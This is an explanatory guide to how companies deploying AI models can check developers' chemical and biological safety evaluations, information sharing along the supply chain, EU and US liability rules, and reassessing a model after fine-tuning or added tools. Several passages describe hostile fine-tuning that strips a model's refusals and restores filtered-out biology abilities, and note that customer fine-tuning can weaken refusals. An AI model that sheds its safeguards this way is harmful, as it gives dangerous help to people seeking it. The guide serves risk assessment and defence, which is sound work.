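The company can keep its own set of harmless prompts and run them every month and after each announced update. It shouldn't write dangerous prompts, because they could be hazardous in themselves and the cloud host might suspend the account. For results on dangerous prompts, it can consult SecureBio's public dashboard, though a result from one channel may not hold on another.

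### Writing down what the product relies on

The last step is a short record that someone can check when the model, the channel or the customers change. For a laboratory assistant that runs on Fable 5.2 through Bedrock, it might look like this:

| Check | What the company relies on | What it must ask or add |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Fable 5.2, with Opus 5 for blocked biology requests | Read both cards; ask for notice if the second model changes |
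| Tests | Mythos 5.2's CB results as evidence of what the model can do behind Fable's filters | Find out how the filters performed, since those results don't cover them |
| Channel | 30-day retention and review by Amazon | Get confirmation for 5.2; check what happens to blocked requests |
| Users | Anthropic's exercises with trained biologists | Check customers' institutions; secure logins; monitor each user |
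| Date | The card of 9 November 2026 | Repeat the harmless prompts monthly; check SecureBio's dashboard |
| Responsibility | Anthropic's and Amazon's terms | Name an employee to handle warnings and report misuse |

If the company can't confirm that a safeguard exists on its channel, it should plan as if there were none. Until it gets an answer, it could add its own filter, restrict the product to vetted institutions or leave out the riskiest features.

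### What suppliers fail to pass on

Many of these questions must be answered by a supplier, who may be hard to reach. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), written for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), examines this problem. It analyses EU rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applications. A biology company has many of the same needs, although the paper doesn't cover CB tests or survey companies.

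Schnurr suggests that suppliers could explain what their product is for, which risks they have found, what they have done about them and how much testing they did. They could also report how performance varies between settings, which conditions make it worse and what vulnerabilities remain. After release, customers need to know about updates, new risks and serious incidents, including incidents in other companies' products that use the same model.

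A company that rents a model from a cloud host may have no contract with the developer or with whoever supplied the data for further training. It may not know who all the suppliers are. It often can't see the host's logs, so after an incident it may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

Schnurr recommends passing information along the existing chain of contracts. The laboratory-assistant company would ask its cloud host, and the host would ask the developer. This is more practical than separate agreements with every supplier, but it depends on every company in the chain handling the question well. The host may not understand a question about refusals in a biology test, or may have no reason to press the developer for a full reply.

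Developers should share some information, such as the change in Opus 5.5's refusals, without being asked, because a customer can't ask about a change it hasn't noticed. For sensitive material, Schnurr suggests confidential exchanges or disclosure to a regulator or a trusted third party, similar to the attestations some AI evaluators already provide.

### Who is responsible if something goes wrong

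A deployer that relies on a developer's results normally keeps its legal duties. Under Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act, suppliers must give the provider of a high-risk system the information and help it needs to comply, but the provider remains responsible for complying. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and they may not cover a general laboratory assistant.

A wider duty under EU market-surveillance law may matter sooner. Schnurr notes that the law requires a provider of any AI system to inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health or safety. If the laboratory-assistant company found that its product had begun to answer dangerous requests, the developer's reassuring system card would not be a good reason to withhold that information.

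The law is unsettled on how far up the supply chain the duty to help extends. Article 25(4) mentions only the high-risk provider and its suppliers, with little on what those suppliers can demand from their own suppliers. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, so that it doesn't bind firms that never expected such a use. That limit is fair to a search engine whose results an AI system happens to use, but less satisfactory when the supplier is the only company that has tested the model for dangerous capabilities. CERRE received support or input for the project from several members, including Microsoft, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions.

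It is also unclear whether a developer could meet this duty by giving sensitive results to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer. Schnurr finds no separate legal basis for this in Article 25(4). A contract might allow the use of a third party, but sending the information only to a regulator would probably need official guidance.

In the United States, NIST notes in its voluntary draft guidance that developers may share responsibility with companies further down the supply chain. California's SB 53 doesn't specify who pays if a deployer's customer causes harm, so that would depend on contracts and general liability law. A deployer could argue that it acted reasonably by relying on the only organisation able to run the tests. An injured person could reply that the deployer never checked whether the safeguards described in the card were present on its own channel.

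The laboratory-assistant company could ask for a contract that gives it notice before a biology filter changes, access to relevant logs after an incident, and a clear statement of who reviews warnings. A small customer has little power to insist on such terms with Anthropic or a large cloud company. If it can't get a promise of notice, it will have to detect the changes itself.

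## Reassessing a model after it has been modified

Matching versions, channels and safeguards is enough only while a deployer uses a model as supplied. Once the deployer trains the model further, connects tools to it or removes a safeguard, the developer's results may understate what the product can do. The deployer can keep using a result if it has good reason to think the change did not affect the relevant abilities or safeguards. Otherwise it needs new evidence, from either a limited comparison or a full evaluation.

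### How a change can overturn a result

Suppose the laboratory-assistant company fine-tunes Heron, Northlake's fictional model, by training it further on a library of laboratory procedures. The company wants only answers in the format its customers use, but Heron may also get better at solving laboratory problems in general, including dangerous ones. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn that training a model in harmless science could produce dangerous abilities as a by-product.

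*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) describes an open-weight model trained on genetic data from which the developers had left out hazardous material. Less than an hour of specialised training on a single chip restored an ability that the omission was supposed to prevent. The researchers measured how well the model made predictions about biological data, not whether anyone could make a weapon with it. The result may not apply to chatbots. The underlying paper, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), acknowledges that leaving out data has sometimes worked better in language models, even after some hostile fine-tuning.

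Training the same model twice on the same data can also give different results. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which does not concern chemical or biological tests, proposes that developers state how often a fine-tuning recipe produces a model that fails its checks. For small recipes, a full audit took minutes to hours of computing. A company that retrains its assistant every month should therefore test every version.

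Giving a model tools can raise its score without further training. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight programming model that Meta compared with three others. A search tool greatly improved the models' scores on questions about biology papers, the only task in the LAB-Bench test suite on which at least one model matched or beat human experts. The tool contained every paper the questions were about, so an ordinary search engine might help less.

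A new tool can also change which risks matter. NIST classes literature review as having many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse, but puts running automated laboratories in a more serious category. If the laboratory assistant starts to control instruments, a test of how well Heron answers questions will no longer cover the main risk.

More computing time per answer may help too, but not always. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, answer each question many times and took the most common answer. Its scores on two biology tests did not improve.

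Removing a model's safeguards can change its evaluation results more than any other modification. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. A copy that OpenAI trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology scored above the human experts. A deployer can also weaken refusals by accident. NIST warns that customers who fine-tune a model through a developer's online service may make it refuse less often.

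### When an earlier result still holds

Modifying a model is much more likely to overturn a finding that it lacks a dangerous ability than a finding that it has one, especially if its score was just below the threshold. If Northlake already assumes that Heron can help a novice, the company should assume the same of its fine-tuned version. It then has to check whether the safeguards still work and whether the fine-tuned model is closer to the next threshold.

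Some changes hardly affect a capability result. If the company shortens the assistant's answers, restricts who may use it or adds a stricter filter, Northlake's tests of what Heron can do will still apply. Results on how often Heron refuses are less likely to hold, because even new instructions from the company could change them.

Developers must make similar judgements about their own changes. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must update its confidential Model Report when a model's abilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires the report to describe foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A deployer can't see the report, but it can ask the developer what those conditions are. It should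 also say which tools it plans to connect, because signatories must test their models with tools like those they know customers will use.

### NIST's proxy-model comparison

Deployers could use NIST's proxy-model comparison to assess a modified model more cheaply. In NIST's example, laboratory studies have found that model A helps people with a dangerous task enough to be a concern. Model B scores significantly lower on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, so its developer might conclude that model B's risk is manageable.

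This reasoning assumes that the quick questions measure the skills that made A helpful, and that B's lower score puts it below the level at which help becomes dangerous. If A was dangerous, the second assumption is hard to check because that level may be unknown. The comparison is much stronger if careful studies found that A gave little help, because B should then give little help too if it is no better at any relevant skill.

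NIST advises developers to choose widely used and well-studied models for comparison. It also advises them to judge the uncertainty of the comparison by how much the two models differ, how those differences might affect their abilities, and how reliable the older tests were. If stronger protections might be needed, NIST suggests testing more often and planning for more safeguards.

The laboratory-assistant company could use the original Heron as model A and its fine-tuned version as model B. Suppose it gives both the same 400 harmless laboratory questions. Heron gets 248 right, or 62%, and the fine-tuned version gets 232, or 58%. If the company treats these as two unrelated scores, the 95% interval for the change runs from an 11-point drop to a 3-point gain, so it can't tell whether the fine-tuned version is weaker.

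It can learn more by comparing the answers question by question. Suppose Heron got 28 questions right that the fine-tuned version got wrong, and the fine-tuned version got 12 right that Heron got wrong. With b = 28, c = 12 and n = 400, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or about 1.6 percentage points. The interval now runs from about 1 to 7 points below Heron, so the fine-tuned version does seem weaker on questions like these.

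But the new version may have improved in one area even though its average fell. Suppose 40 of the questions concern one laboratory technique. Heron got 20 of them right, and the new version got the same 20 and 9 more, raising the score from 50% to 72.5%. If the technique is a major obstacle for attackers, the new version could be more dangerous than Heron despite its lower average. A company that checks many groups of questions will sometimes find a large rise by chance, so it should repeat the test with new questions on the same technique.

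The company would have missed this if none of its questions had covered the technique. The comparison also carries over any mistake in the original result. If Northlake wrongly judged Heron to be harmless, a slightly weaker version could still be dangerous.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU Code lets developers make a comparison of this kind in place of some of their usual duties. A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model for a particular risk, such as chemical and biological weapons. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

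- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or the developer has fully assessed it, judged its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its Model Report.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models.
- The signatory has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

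The new model must meet three more:

- The signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which it could cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of both general abilities and abilities specific to the risk. The signatory may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The signatory knows of no differences in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

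The signatory must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

A model that qualifies does not need an independent outside evaluation of that risk before release, and the developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards. The developer can also skip the public summary of its Model Report and, if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the six-monthly updates. The developer must still send the AI Office a Model Report explaining how the model meets the conditions.

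These conditions address some weaknesses of simply comparing scores. For example, a signatory that gives a model new laboratory tools has to consider whether they create a new route to harm, even if the benchmark scores stay the same. But it only has to consider differences it knows about or can reasonably foresee, so it could still miss an improvement in a skill it never tested. Equal scores also mean little if the benchmark is easy for both models.

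The rule for older models leaves the most obvious gap, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if the AI Office never received a report on it. This matters more for smaller models than for the newest ones, which would score far above any reference that old. If a reference turns out to be unsafe, a developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

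The laboratory-assistant company probably could not use the rule, which is for signatories that provide systemic-risk models. A company that rents Heron also doesn't know enough about its design to satisfy the second condition. It can still use the conditions as a checklist. It should also ask whether Northlake relied on the rule for Heron, because if it did, there may be no outside evaluation of Heron itself.

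### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties

A company that modifies someone else's model can become its legal "provider" in the EU, with duties like those of the original developer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

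If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Suppose Heron has 50 billion parameters and took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The threshold is a third of that, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The company fine-tunes Heron on 100 million word fragments. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each fragment, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. The company could do this more than 200,000 times before reaching the threshold.

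If the original model had no systemic risk, a modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original did have systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties to assess and reduce that risk.

It may be unclear who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service. The Commission suggests that control of the model's parameters may be an important factor. If Northlake keeps the parameters on its own servers, it may remain the provider even though the laboratory-assistant company chose the fine-tuning data. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces such problems to the AI Act, which does not clearly define an AI model and so leaves doubt about when a modified one counts as new.

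### Whether computing power tracks the danger

The Commission chose a threshold that companies can usually calculate before they start, without running hazardous tests. Setting it relative to the original model also avoids penalising companies that modify small models. The Commission currently expects few modifications to cross the threshold and says it may change its approach.

Computing power is still a poor guide to chemical and biological risk. The chip in the study that Wei and colleagues describe can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so in an hour it performs fewer than 4 × 10¹⁸, about a ten-thousandth of even the lower fallback threshold. Adding a search tool or a laboratory robot uses no training compute at all. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing thresholds, none imposes duties based on the computing a model uses to answer questions.

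A company that fine-tunes a model on a modest amount of biology data can expect to stay outside these rules, however much the data improves the model's capabilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the exceptional cases specifically as those above the one-third computing threshold. The Commission's wording still leaves some room for the rules to cover a small but dangerous change, because the threshold is only indicative and the underlying test is a significant difference in capabilities or risk.

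Specialised biology models may escape the rules for a different reason. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that their status is unclear because the Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model partly in terms of language. The paper suggests dropping the language requirement or adding a test for models that perform many different tasks within one field. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could make either change on its own.

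The compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has to file documents, but a deployer shouldn't use it to decide whether to retest a model.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case because the download includes no system-level safeguards and the developer can't recall the model once it is released. NIST suggests offering a model through an online service before releasing its weights, to learn how people use it. A company that downloads a model may have no contract with the developer, so the published model card may be the only evaluation information it has.

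OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of such a model should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, gave it further training in biology and let it search the web.

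Modifying gpt-oss raised its scores substantially on many biology tests. On OpenAI's own tests, the modified model beat a version of o3 without the usual refusals by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was also below it.

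OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it added little to what they could already do. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models, so it probably underestimated them, which makes its conclusion about added risk cautious. The comparison with o3 is more open to question because it depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. Reed and colleagues found that the o3 card did not specify which results would have changed that judgement.

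A test like this is unusually useful to deployers. A company that fine-tunes gpt-oss for ordinary laboratory work is unlikely to increase its chemical and biological capabilities more than OpenAI did with its best training methods, so the company can treat OpenAI's scores as a rough upper limit. The limit gets less reliable as training methods and tools improve.

Meta's report on Code World Model, dated May 2026, gives no such limit. Meta assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test hostile fine-tuning, though it intends to in future. It compared the model with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. The table shows some of the scores.

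| Test | Code World Model | Other three models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 25.7% to 40.7% | 22% |
| Human pathogens | 31.2% | 33.2% to 48.1% | 31% |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | 17.7% | 12.5% to 25% | Not given |
| Multiple-choice chemistry | 64.6% | 65.9% to 76.5% | Not given |

Meta describes Code World Model as consistently at or below the level of the other models, but it clearly beat Qwen3-Coder at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It still scored below gpt-oss, which an attacker could download instead, and this supports Meta's claim about added risk. It does not show that Code World Model is harmless, since its scores on the first two tests were close to those of experts. The evidence on chemistry is limited because only one of the tests covered it.

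Meta's conclusion also depends partly on earlier judgements about other companies' models. OpenAI accepted the risk of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with o3, and Meta then used gpt-oss as one of its own comparisons. If OpenAI underestimated o3's risk, the mistake could affect the assessments of all three models.

More recent open-weight models are much larger. The licence for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, lets companies fine-tune it and sell modified versions, subject to a use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. The smallest version needs at least four high-end chips, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Both articles report on coding performance and efficiency but give no chemical or biological results, so a deployer should look for those in Amazon's own documents.

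It should do the same for Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1. Good coding scores are not a substitute for this, and neither is a low score on chemical and biological evaluations or a high refusal rate if only the released version was tested. A deployer should check whether the developer fine-tuned the model to find its limits, tested it with tools, and covered chemistry as well as biology.

A company that runs Ergo on Amazon's Bedrock service instead would not get the monitoring that Anthropic requires for Fable. Business Standard reports that Amazon does not store Ergo's prompts and answers there, so the company would need its own way to notice a customer who makes hundreds of suspicious requests.

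### Choosing what to do with a modified model

The company should first list every change to the model's training, tools, computing time, safeguards and users. It can then choose one of four courses of action.

| Decision | When it is appropriate | Example for the laboratory assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the result | The change is unlikely to add a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard | A stricter filter or a shorter answer format |
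| Run a cheap comparison | The change might matter, and the developer tested the original well | Fine-tuning on common procedures, or adding literature search |
| Commission a full test | The comparison shows a worrying rise, the change adds a skill that no test covered, or the original evidence was weak | Control of laboratory instruments |
| Do not deploy | The model may be dangerous and the company can't get adequate tests or safeguards | A capable open-weight model with its refusals removed and no filter |

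To compare the original and modified models without running a full test, the company should give both the same harmless questions, with the tools each would have in the product. It should count refusals separately and compare scores on each subject as well as the average. Before it starts, it should decide how large a rise in scores would lead to a full test. For questions on dangerous topics, it can ask the developer or an outside evaluator to run a private test.

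For a full test, the evaluator needs both the finished product, including its tools, and a version without the safeguards. If the company can't provide them, it may still be able to release a more limited product. For example, the laboratory assistant could suggest an experiment and leave a trained person to operate the instruments.

If the company plans to publish its modified model for others to download, it should first commission a full test that includes hostile fine-tuning, even if the cheap comparison found no problem.

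Later versions need the same checks. The company should compare each one with the original Heron as well as with the previous version, so that small increases don't add up unnoticed.
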